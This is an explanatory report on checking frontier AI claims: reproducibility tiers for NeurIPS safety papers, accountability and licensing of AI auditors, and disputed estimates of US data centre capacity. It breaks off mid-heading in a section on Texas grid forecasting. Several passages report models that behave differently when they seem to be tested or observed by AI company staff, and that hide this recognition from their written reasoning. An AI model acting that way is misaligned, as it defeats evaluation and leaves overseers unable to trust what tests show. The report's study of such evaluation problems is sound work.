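NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) focuses on research papers and argues that the safety claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce.

Under the proposal, authors would have to submit a *claim inventory* if they argue that an advanced model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They would also have to submit one if they report any test, whatever its result, of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself or deceive strategically. The inventory lists each claim, its tier, the evidence needed to check it, and exactly which version of the model the authors tested and how.

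| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| T1, public | Anyone | Whatever the evidence would ordinarily support |
| T2, controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| T3, restricted | Nobody outside | Background only; not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

T3 works somewhat like the inferred category in mining. Authors may mention a T3 claim, as a company may report inferred ounces, but they can't base a paper's main conclusion on it. At every tier, they must also explain any uncertainty that their test conditions introduce.

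For T2 claims, a panel would receive the prompts, scoring rules and threshold definitions under a confidentiality agreement. Its five to seven members would come from national AI institutes and from academics with no ties to the developers. They would serve three-year terms and step aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years. A log would record who opened which files. The panel could decide that the material was safe to publish. Otherwise, it would issue a public statement on whether the evidence was adequate, while ordinary reviewers judged the paper's scientific contribution. A single expert could replace the panel if the material was confidential but not hazardous.

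NeurIPS lacks secure facilities for the reviews, so government institutes or organisations such as METR would host them. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with the inventory alone and later testing the panel on at most five papers a year.

The weakness is that developers make many of their most important safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they don't submit to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is probably true when they have a new training method, but Anthropic published its August risk report without peer review.

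### One claim on three scales

To illustrate their scheme, Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a paper claiming that a model's help with weapons stays below a danger threshold. The fictional researchers gave the model 2,400 prompts with its safeguards switched off, but no tools or worked examples. They didn't estimate how often the automated judge was wrong, or account for the chance that the model recognised the test and behaved differently.

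The report could score well under STREAM, which gives credit for describing these conditions. The claim could go in T2, where a panel can see the prompts. An auditor with AAL-2 access could spend months confirming that the test was run exactly as described. Yet the result would still provide little evidence of what the model could do with tools. Under the previous section's grades for claims of absence, it would be "Not found", which is for tests that find nothing but set no firm limit.

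| Scheme | What a higher grade means |
|---|---|
| STREAM score | The report leaves out less |
| AI Assurance Level | The auditor has checked more and taken less on trust |
| NeurIPS tier | More people can examine the evidence |
| Mining category | The expert is more confident in the quantity itself |

Assurance levels are the closest match to the mining categories because they describe the auditor's confidence. But the level depends mainly on how much time and access the auditor has, and the confidence is in a conclusion about the company's practices, which could be that its safeguards are very poor.

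The technical report, site visit and publication rules in mining codes roughly correspond to the three AI proposals. Mining codes also require the expert to choose a category for the estimate, but none of the proposals would require anyone to assign a comparable grade to the ability or the risk.

### Looking for AI's qualified person

Someone must choose the category for each claim and be accountable for that choice. AI evaluators work under few of the rules and institutions that hold a mining expert in Canada accountable for a signed report.

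| | Canadian mining | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A professional association admits members | Apparently no equivalent body |
| Experience | At least five years in the field, with experience relevant to the project | No common minimum |
| Signature | Each expert certifies specific parts of the report | The evaluator and developer decide |
| Discipline | The association can suspend or expel a member | Mainly loss of reputation, clients or access |
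| Liability | Investors can sometimes sue the expert | Unsettled |

Revoking an evaluator's access is a particularly bad form of discipline, because a developer could use it to punish criticism as easily as carelessness.

The experience rule would be hard to copy. Someone with five years in AI evaluation at the end of 2026 would have started in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, on models that could do very little of what today's can. Requiring relevant experience makes more sense. Years spent breaking into computer networks would probably qualify someone to test a model's hacking ability, but not to judge whether it has goals its developer did not intend.

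The person who checks a developer's claims could be its own employee, since established Canadian mining companies can mostly use their own staff. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Some companies may have such people without mentioning them in their policies. But having an internal auditor does not guarantee independence, since Shell's reported to the managers whose figures he checked.

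Outside auditors could be specialist evaluators such as METR or firms that already certify companies' computer security. Evaluators understand how models behave, while certifiers know how to document evidence and manage conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), who heads one such certifier, argues in *Schellman CEO* that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. They cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves the results. In Canada, several qualified persons can each sign for their own part of a technical report. AI probably needs both. A biologist could sign for the weapons tests and a security engineer for protection against theft, so nobody would have to vouch for work they don't understand.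 The lead auditor would answer for how the parts fit together, which is where abstraction errors arise.

### Whether to create a profession

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which AI developers promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. The omission is real, although Schellman sells accredited reviews and would gain from a stricter definition.

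A licensed profession of AI evaluators could help fill this gap. Evaluators who could lose their licence would have more reason to refuse clients who wanted a softer report. Written professional standards would also help courts judge whether someone had been careless. The judge in the Bre-X case largely lacked such standards.

There may not be enough qualified auditors, however. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Many people with the right skills also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. They also suggest training academics, who often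 already have the technical skills.

The auditors would also have few clients. Other professions often worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Canada's mining rule is far looser, since a consultant loses independent status only if most of their income over three years came from the company.

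Even a generous limit on fees would leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors would come to see the staff as colleagues. Chiodo shares that worry but says auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating the evaluators might reduce the risk of capture, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

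Another objection is that there is no agreed method yet for assessing AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the difficulty of building tests that measure what assessors intend. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to be more cautious and to reason for longer. The effects were small on average, but drill core does not change with the person inspecting it. Newer models also no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised who is asking.

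AI evaluation could become a profession even while its methods are unsettled. Mining experts choose and defend their own estimation methods, and AI evaluators could do the same. But evaluators also lack clear promises to audit against. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and an auditor can't determine whether a company has kept a promise worded that way.

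Formal requirements could also leave auditing to large firms that are better at documenting controls than at finding dangerous behaviour. Desai warns that expensive reviews would shut out smaller developers, and costly accreditation could do the same to small evaluators. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. That body would find it hard to withdraw accreditation if only two or three firms could do the audits.

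### What an evaluator should be liable for

Liability like that of a qualified person in Canada could ruin an AI evaluator. A firm that earned $600,000 for an audit could not pay for the damage from a major cyberattack, and insurers might not cover it. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems. A developer might also sue an evaluator if an unfavourable report hurt the developer's share price.

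The proposals include legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, drafted so that at least one of the auditor and the developer is always liable for harm. Mining law is a useful starting point because the company remains primarily responsible for what it tells the public. An AI evaluator could similarly be held responsible for careless testing or a false statement, but not for all the harm a model causes.

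Holding evaluators liable for careless testing requires some agreement on what counts as careless. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 100 of an evaluator's attempts but succeeds on an attacker's 150th, a court would have to decide whether 100 attempts were enough. A published professional minimum would help both sides in such a case, though evaluators might then stop at the minimum.

### Registers before licences

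Lawmakers have moved faster than the auditing profession. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California enacted SB 813, which sets criteria for designating organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

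Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must open by 1 January 2029 and that, from that date, only registered people may carry out audits covered by the law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

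Before the governor signed AB 1405, CalMatters described a version under which auditors would pay an annual fee and receive a registration number, and members of the public could report misconduct. A 2025 version came closer to the mining model. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required each auditor to sign and date a statement certifying that the audit was complete, keep records for ten years and avoid knowingly making a material misrepresentation. The ban on misrepresentation would not have covered an honest but careless auditor. Under a 2025 version that the California Assembly analysed, the auditor could also be a partnership or corporation, whereas a mining code requires a named individual.

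A public register lists auditors but doesn't prove they are competent. Their quality will depend heavily on the standards that working groups will help California write under SB 813. Ontario created its licensing body for geoscientists months before its mining rule took effect, whereas Illinois has required audits even though no state yet licenses the auditors.

Desai reports that two private bodies, the accountants' institute AICPA and the certifier AIUC, now offer a joint review of AI agents. It combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests, repeated every quarter. In a proposal that came after STREAM, Vishwarupe and colleagues aligned their claim inventory with it.

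Virginia may come closest to creating an AI equivalent of the qualified person in mineral reporting. It has told a legislative commission to study licensing for independent auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that has advised lawmakers on such measures. The group expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

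## How much data centre capacity was really coming in 2026

In 2026, several firms estimated how much new data centre capacity was due to open in the United States that year, and their figures ranged from 12 to 24 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The estimates varied this much even though compute claims should be easier to check than claims about capability or safety, since anyone can buy a satellite image of a data centre, while an evaluator needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

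### Two counts that came out at half

The dispute began with Sightline Climate, a data firm that had tracked 777 data centre projects of more than 50 megawatts announced worldwide since 2024. They totalled about 190 gigawatts (GW), according to Construction Owners' *PowerStack Newsletter Highlights Data Center Delays*. About 16 GW of this, in 140 projects, was due to open in 2026. In February Sightline reported that 5 GW of that was under construction and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, as Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* recounts. A large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late.

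Sightline did not expect most of those projects to be cancelled. It had recorded only nine cancellations, although 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had opened late, according to Latitude Media. In April Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the United States alone, with 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Within days other outlets reported that half of America's planned data centres had been delayed or cancelled.

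In a June note that The Register described, the investment bank Jefferies then counted 24 GW scheduled for the United States in 2026, with half of it, 12 GW, under construction. For 2027 and 2028, it thought that substantial construction had yet to begin on as much as 80% of the planned capacity. Jefferies had counted twice as much American capacity as Sightline, both planned and under construction, so the two firms agreed less than they seemed to.

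### A higher forecast and a lower one

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, rejected this account. Its article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argued that Sightline's list is dominated by big, publicised projects from inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis used satellite images to count more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. It said much of the supposedly delayed capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one developer had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but images showed no work at the site.

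According to SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, SemiAnalysis forecast that 21 GW of data centre capacity would open in 2026. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, expected only 14–16 GW. About 2 GW of the 21 was planned for land that nobody had yet cleared, and several more gigawatts would have to open sooner than similar projects usually do. Those projects would have to total 3 to 5 GW to account for the rest of the difference.

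All four firms have something to sell. Sightline Climate sells its reports to investors, utilities, developers and equipment makers. Jefferies serves investors who trade shares in the companies involved. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to its *Datacenter Industry Model* to cloud companies, chip firms and investors, and SynMax's post ends with a sales contact's email address. None has an obvious reason to prefer a high or low total, but SemiAnalysis and SynMax both win customers by showing that somebody else's figure is wrong.

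Two outside estimates are closer to SynMax's. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* estimates 15.5 GW for the United States, based on expected server shipments. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives 13.6 GW, but doesn't make clear whether that figure allows for delays. It describes 13.6 GW as the capacity *scheduled* for 2026, but it also forecasts 11.5 GW for the last three quarters after allowing for delays. Adding the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter gives 13.7 GW, almost the same total.

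### What had opened

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a count of the American data centre capacity energised during the year. The US government keeps a monthly register of power plants but has no equivalent for data centres.

The closest evidence comes from SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, which tests old forecasts against what opened. On 8 September 2025, a commercial database listed 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time. Another 5.3 GW came from projects that were not in the database in September. SynMax puts the total at about 10 GW, slightly less than the sum of these two figures. The 11 GW forecast was nearly right only because the projects missing from the database roughly offset those that did not open on time.

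This result partly supports both sides. Half the listed capacity was late, as the pessimists expected. But lists also omit much of what gets built, as SemiAnalysis argued, and that weakens SynMax's forecast. SynMax dismissed the 21 GW figure because it saw no evidence of missing projects, yet projects missing from its partner's database had supplied about half of the capacity that opened.

If SynMax's 10 GW opened over the ten months or so after the database's date, the pace was about 12 GW a year. Reaching 14 GW in 2026 would require a somewhat faster pace, and reaching 21 GW a much faster one. There are signs that the pace is increasing. Oracle, which rents computing to OpenAI, told investors in September that it had delivered 850 MW since the previous quarter ended, almost three times what it delivered in that quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital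 expenditures*. SynMax's range still looks the most likely, though the actual figure seems somewhat more likely to fall above it than below.

Estimates of new capacity differ even for 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW worldwide, and Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026). Goldman counted 8.5 GW in the United States alone.

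### Why the counts differ

Some of the gap arises because firms count different projects. Sightline leaves out anything under 50 MW or announced before 2024, which probably explains why its 2025 total for the world was lower than Goldman's for the United States. The small sites matter to AI companies. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for data centres of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running behind.

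Duplicate requests, however, inflate the pipeline. Goldman notes that developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. *Data Centers and Power* (Miller, 2026) explains that several companies may also request power to serve the same prospective customer. If a customer wants 500 MW and three developers each announce a campus of that size to win the contract, the pipeline grows by 1.5 GW. When one developer wins and the others withdraw, journalists can report that two-thirds of the capacity was cancelled, even though the customer got its full 500 MW.

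"Under construction" has no fixed meaning either. BloombergNEF counted 23.1 GW under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025 (Arnold, *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*). MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) put the total at more than 47 GW two months later, a difference too large to be explained by new construction. SynMax treats cleared land as the first real sign of progress, while others wait until walls are up. Firms can also count either a whole campus or only the building going up on it.

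Large campuses open in phases, so it is a mistake to count all of a campus's capacity in a year when only part of it is due. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas, with 50 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that counted all 1.2 GW in 2026. If the 50 MW is late, those estimates would overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

Firms also measure power at different points. *Facility power* is everything the site can draw, including cooling and lighting. *IT power* is the part that reaches the computing equipment. SemiAnalysis tracks IT power, so its 21 GW would be about 25 to 29 GW of facility power at the typical facility-to-IT ratios of 1.2 to 1.4. If SynMax's forecast is in facility power, the two firms disagree by much more than they appear to.

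### From gigawatts to operations per second

How much computing a gigawatt of electricity supports depends on the cooling, the chips and the kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI, the institute behind the FrontierMath test, also keeps records on large AI data centres and publishes its conversion formulas in its *Methodology*. These formulas can be applied to OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, which has eight near-identical buildings.

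| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 147 MW for each of eight buildings | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | Divide by about 1.43 for cooling and other overheads | 824 MW |
| Chips | 2,060 watts each, including a share of the servers and network | 400,000 |
| Peak speed | 5.04 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip | 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second |
| H100-equivalents | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each | 1.02 million |

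The last row uses Epoch's standard unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The chip count comes from the builder, Crusoe, which disclosed 50,000 chips per building. Oracle's figures support that count. Oracle's delivered share of the campus rose from 42% in June to 75% in September, an increase of 33 percentage points. On a campus of 400,000 chips, that is 132,000, and Oracle said it had delivered 131,000 there in the quarter.

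All these speeds are peaks for calculations with 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch believes most leading training runs use. Nvidia usually quotes twice these speeds in its data sheets because it assumes the chips can skip zeros, a shortcut most work can't use. A training run that used the whole campus for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations.

Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch projects that a 2 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due to be complete in late 2028, will have the computing power of 4.2 million H100s. So a company that announces "one gigawatt" could mean different amounts of computing power, depending on the chips it uses.

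| Chips | One gigawatt of facility power | One gigawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Those at Abilene | 0.87 million H100-equivalents | 1.24 million |
| Those Epoch expects at Shackelford | 2.1 million | 3.0 million |

The largest figure is about three and a half times the smallest. The bottom row is itself a forecast, because it depends on a trend in chip efficiency continuing.

### A site visit from orbit

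Canada's mining rule requires an expert to visit the property. Satellites can inspect data centres more cheaply and more often, and the owner can't refuse. AI chips give off so much heat that most large sites need rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch's researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the IT power. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, within 1% of the capacity in a permit document.

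The method works less well elsewhere. Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building because it mistook one type of cooling for another. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment.

Images can also contradict a company's claims. In September 2025, an executive at the developer DataOne said that a 50 MW building in New Jersey was about to be delivered. Knuhtsen and colleagues could see cooling units for only half of it, and the rest were still being installed three months later.

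Satellite images don't easily show whether the equipment inside a data centre has power. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed 0.6 GW as operating at Abilene because four buildings looked finished. Five days later, a post by Oracle implied that only two were running, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction to about 0.3 GW. SynMax uses drones with thermal cameras to look for the heat of working chips, which would have settled the question. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 Operational* describes the opposite error, in which a commercial database expected a site to start on 30 November but drones found it already running in July.

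No camera can show a loan agreement, a lease or a pipeline dispute. For those, an inspector needs documents.

### Categories for planned capacity

A reserve-style code could sort compute claims into four categories. These are an illustration, and no standard of this kind exists.

| Category | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Announced | A named site and a planned size |
| Contracted | Signed agreements for land, power and a tenant |
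| Under construction | Building work on that phase, with permits granted, main equipment ordered and money to finish |
| Energised | Power connected and computing equipment able to run |

The company would classify each phase separately and give both facility and IT power. It could not add Announced capacity to the other categories, just as Canadian mining companies can't add inferred ounces to theirs. Every claim would also have to name the site and the claimant's role there. Crusoe built Abilene, Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them, so all three companies could truthfully advertise the same 1.2 GW.

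Six modifying factors would decide whether a phase keeps its category.

| Factor | A doubt that would lower the category |
|---|---|
| Land | The developer holds several sites and means to build on one |
| Permits | The approved power plant is too small for the campus |
| Grid connection or on-site power | The gas pipeline has no approved route |
| Equipment | Nobody has ordered the transformers, which can take years to arrive |
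| Finance | The developer can't pay the deposits that hold a place in the manufacturer's queue |
| Tenant | The developer is still looking for a customer |

Knuhtsen and colleagues apply a looser test, counting a project as credible once it has two, or preferably all three, of land, power and permits. That may be good enough for a forecaster with thousands of sites, whose errors partly average out, but it is too lenient for a company describing its own campus, because a data centre with land and permits but no electricity can't run any chips. A time limit like the oil industry's five-year rule could also move a phase back to Contracted if its opening date kept slipping.

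The closest published proposal, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), would have developers file itemised, auditable reports on the computing they use to create a model. It does not cover planned capacity, but the same format would suit a planned campus, with a line for each building and a reason for each estimate.

### Stargate's ten gigawatts

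Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. That September, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had nearly 7 GW of "planned capacity" and was on course to secure the full 10 GW by the end of the year. In April 2026, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed 10 GW, years ahead of its 2029 target.

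Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the 10 GW OpenAI claimed to have reached was capacity under signed contracts, and that Stargate had become a catchall name for all of the company's data centre plans. The total included 2 GW from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Epoch's corrected estimate is that about 0.3 GW was running at the time at Abilene, the only one of the seven American Stargate sites in operation. Some of the other contracts may have covered capacity that was already running, but OpenAI gave no breakdown.

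OpenAI said it had added more than 3 GW in the 90 days before the April announcement. Unless its total was well above 10 GW, it had only about 7 GW at the end of January and so had missed its September forecast for the end of 2025. A code with a reconciliation rule would have required OpenAI to mention this next to the words "ahead of schedule".

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now lists all 824 MW of IT power as current. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch dated the last two buildings to 1 November by extrapolating from how long an earlier one took, and its latest satellite image is from July. Under the scheme above, those two would stay classified as "Under construction" until someone confirmed they had power.

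At Shackelford, permits were the limiting factor for most of the year. Construction was well advanced by October, but the state had approved on-site gas engines for only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. On 19 November it approved 2,582 MW, as Thomas (2026) reported in the newsletter of Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects. The day before, more than half of the campus could have ranked no higher than Contracted, regardless of how much had been built.

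The New Mexico site is in a worse position. Oracle planned to power it with gas turbines, then withdrew the permit applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. These also need gas, and the pipeline has no approved route. The state refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June Oracle still told investors that it would deliver capacity there in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power before 2029. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents for late 2028. The foundations exist, but the site stays at Contracted because its gas supply is in doubt.

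Applied to the seven sites, using Epoch's figures for facility power, the scheme gives these totals.

| Category, December 2026 | Capacity | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Energised | 0.9 GW | Abilene, six buildings |
| Under construction | 0.3 to 6.2 GW | Abilene's last two buildings, plus those already begun at Shackelford and Milam County (Texas), Port Washington (Wisconsin) and Saline Township (Michigan) |
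| Contracted | 2.2 to 8.1 GW | New Mexico, plus buildings not yet begun at those four sites |
| Announced | Up to 0.3 GW | Lordstown, Ohio |

The ranges are wide because public records don't show how many buildings construction has started on. When Epoch surveyed the sites in April, only the first of Shackelford's ten buildings was getting its roof. The higher Under construction figure also assumes that the four sites have their permits, equipment and finance. OpenAI and its partners could quickly narrow the range, but Stargate doesn't publish its timelines, according to Latitude Media. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, so Sightline could tell that about a quarter of its recent pipeline was late.

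The seven sites are not the same as OpenAI's 10 GW of contracts, and neither includes the separate 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased from a SoftBank company in August (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). "OpenAI's ten gigawatts" can now mean either the contracts or the campus.

### Which categories a forecaster should count

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that the computing power available for training will keep growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Stargate's Abilene site will have about 1 million when full. Each of the five big sites after it would have at least 2.5 million at full size, but Epoch expects none of them to be complete before the end of 2028. A forecast that places such a run at a single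 Stargate site before then depends on buildings that had no power in 2026.

A simple model shows how much the choice of category matters. Suppose the computing that matters for AI progress doubles every seven months, the pace that *Largest AI Data Center* gives for the biggest single site. If only half of the expected capacity arrives, progress in computing runs seven months late, and if only a quarter arrives, it runs 14 months late. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that a quarter of the capacity planned for sites of more than 100 MW will arrive. The model gives the following delays for the Stargate sites at the end of 2028.

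| Sites counted | H100-equivalents | Delay compared with counting everything |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18 million | None |
| Without New Mexico and Lordstown | 13 million | 3 months |
| Abilene alone | 1 million | 29 months |

AI also improves through better software. If software contributed as much as hardware, each delay would be half as long. Developers can also rent capacity elsewhere, as OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to do with small sites.

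The bottom row is too low to be a sensible forecast, because two years is long enough to finish buildings that have barely started. SynMax's test suggests that a strict count can be far too low even over nine months. Counting only the listed projects that opened on time would have predicted 5.5 GW, but about 10 GW arrived. For the coming year, a forecaster could start with capacity under construction, subtract some for delays and add some for projects not yet listed. Goldman found that 72% of data centres scheduled for the next four quarters have historically opened on time. Forecasts further out should include some Contracted capacity, but nobody has measured how much of it gets built, because companies don't report it as a separate category.

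Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX plans to build about 13 GW in 2027 and had 3.6 GW under construction by early November 2026. They have identified sites for more than 9 GW and think the full plan is possible, although it would roughly equal all the capacity Google has built since 1999.

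## How Texas and Ohio sort real power requests from speculative ones

Counting data centres that are never built makes a forecast wrong. It can also lead a utility to build power lines for customers who never arrive, and everyone else on the grid may have to pay for them. Texas and Ohio have both tried to find out which requests for power are real. Texas began by checking what had happened to earlier requests, while Ohio asked developers for long financial commitments.

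Utilities have trouble spotting the duplicate requests that inflate national counts of planned capacity. Developers choose among their sites after learning how soon and how cheaply they can get a connection, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers*. If a developer that wants one 300 MW campus applies to four utilities, none of them can tell from its own paperwork whether the campus will be built in its territory, and the developer hasn't decided yet.

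### Contracts and letters in Texas

ERCOT runs the grid that serves most of Texas. Before 2024, its forecasts included a large new customer only if that customer had signed a contract. Under a 2023 law, ERCOT must also include projects without a contract if an officer of the local utility vouches for them in a letter. In the presentation *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, ERCOT forecasters Lamb and Morris (2025) noted that ERCOT had "limited data" to verify these projects.

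The letters soon covered more data centre capacity than the contracts did. ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update 2025-2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) reports 281 projects with letters, up from 92. Utilities expected 78 GW of data centre demand by 2030, up from about 30 GW in the 2024 forecast. Letters accounted for 55 GW of the 78 GW, leaving about 23 GW for signed contracts. In all, the utilities expected Texas to need 218 GW in 2031, although demand had never exceeded 86 GW.

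### Discounting by track record

ERCOT then checked how earlier requests had turned out. Of the officer-letter capacity due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power they had requested. As Haesler explained in *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), ERCOT applied both percentages to any data centre that had a letter but no contract. This reduced a 100 MW request to 55.4 MW, then to 27.6 MW.

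In April 2025 ERCOT also planned to count only 49.8% of the power requested by data centres with signed contracts, and to assume that every large project would open 180 days late. It had dropped both ideas by June, when the Public Utility Commission of Texas let it use the discounted forecast to plan transmission lines.

| A 100 MW data centre with | Utilities' forecast | ERCOT, April 2025 | ERCOT, June 2025 |
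|---|---|---|---|
| A signed contract | 100 MW | 49.8 MW | 100 MW |
| An officer's letter | 100 MW | 27.6 MW | 27.6 MW |

The June method leaves about 38 GW of the 78 GW of data centres, and the April method leaves about 27 GW. ERCOT's forecast of total demand in 2031 fell to between 150 and 156 GW.

Counting contracts in full seems to overestimate future demand. Most of the data centres due between 2022 and 2024 presumably had contracts, yet on average they drew half the power they had requested. A contract makes a data centre more likely to open, but not more likely to use all the power it requested. ERCOT may still have been right to plan for the full amount, since a utility has to be able to deliver what it has promised.

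The discount for letters could be too harsh. A project due in December 2024 had only two months to open before ERCOT counted it as missing, so some late projects were counted as lost in calculating the 55.4%. If the 49.8% includes data centres that had not opened, multiplying the two percentages counts some failures twice. New campuses also take years to fill with equipment. But the discount could also be too lenient, because both percentages come from projects planned before the rush for AI computing, when developers had less reason to apply in many places at once.

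### Categories instead of a discount

ERCOT's next forecast, a preliminary one published in April 2026, was higher still, at 368 GW for 2032. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, called the figure "higher than expected future load growth" in the announcement.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the regulator two ways to correct the forecast. ERCOT could check how many of the computing projects listed in 2025 and due by 1 March 2026 had received power, and discount the rest accordingly. Or it could use the results of Batch Zero, a new joint study of requests for 75 MW or more. Batch Zero has three categories (ERCOT, 2026).

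| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Base Load | Mature, fully studied projects, which get all the power they asked for |
| Studied Load | Projects for which ERCOT will work out how much the grid can reliably supply |
| Excluded Load | Projects that are not far enough along and must wait for a later batch |

Developers had requested more than 450 GW, and ERCOT expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify as Base or Studied Load. In June the regulator told ERCOT to use only the Base Load figure in the adjusted forecast, much as a mineral reserve code keeps poorly supported quantities out of the total. The commissioners said this would base planning on actual numbers, but a project qualifies as Base Load by completing its studies, and they rejected the option based on actual outcomes. They could keep the rule and still take outcomes into account if ERCOT checked each year how much of the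 Base Load had received power.

By August the queue had reached 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in it. ERCOT delayed its Batch Zero review as a result, according to Walton (2026) in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. ERCOT had apparently not published the results by early December 2026.

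### What Texas asks of large users

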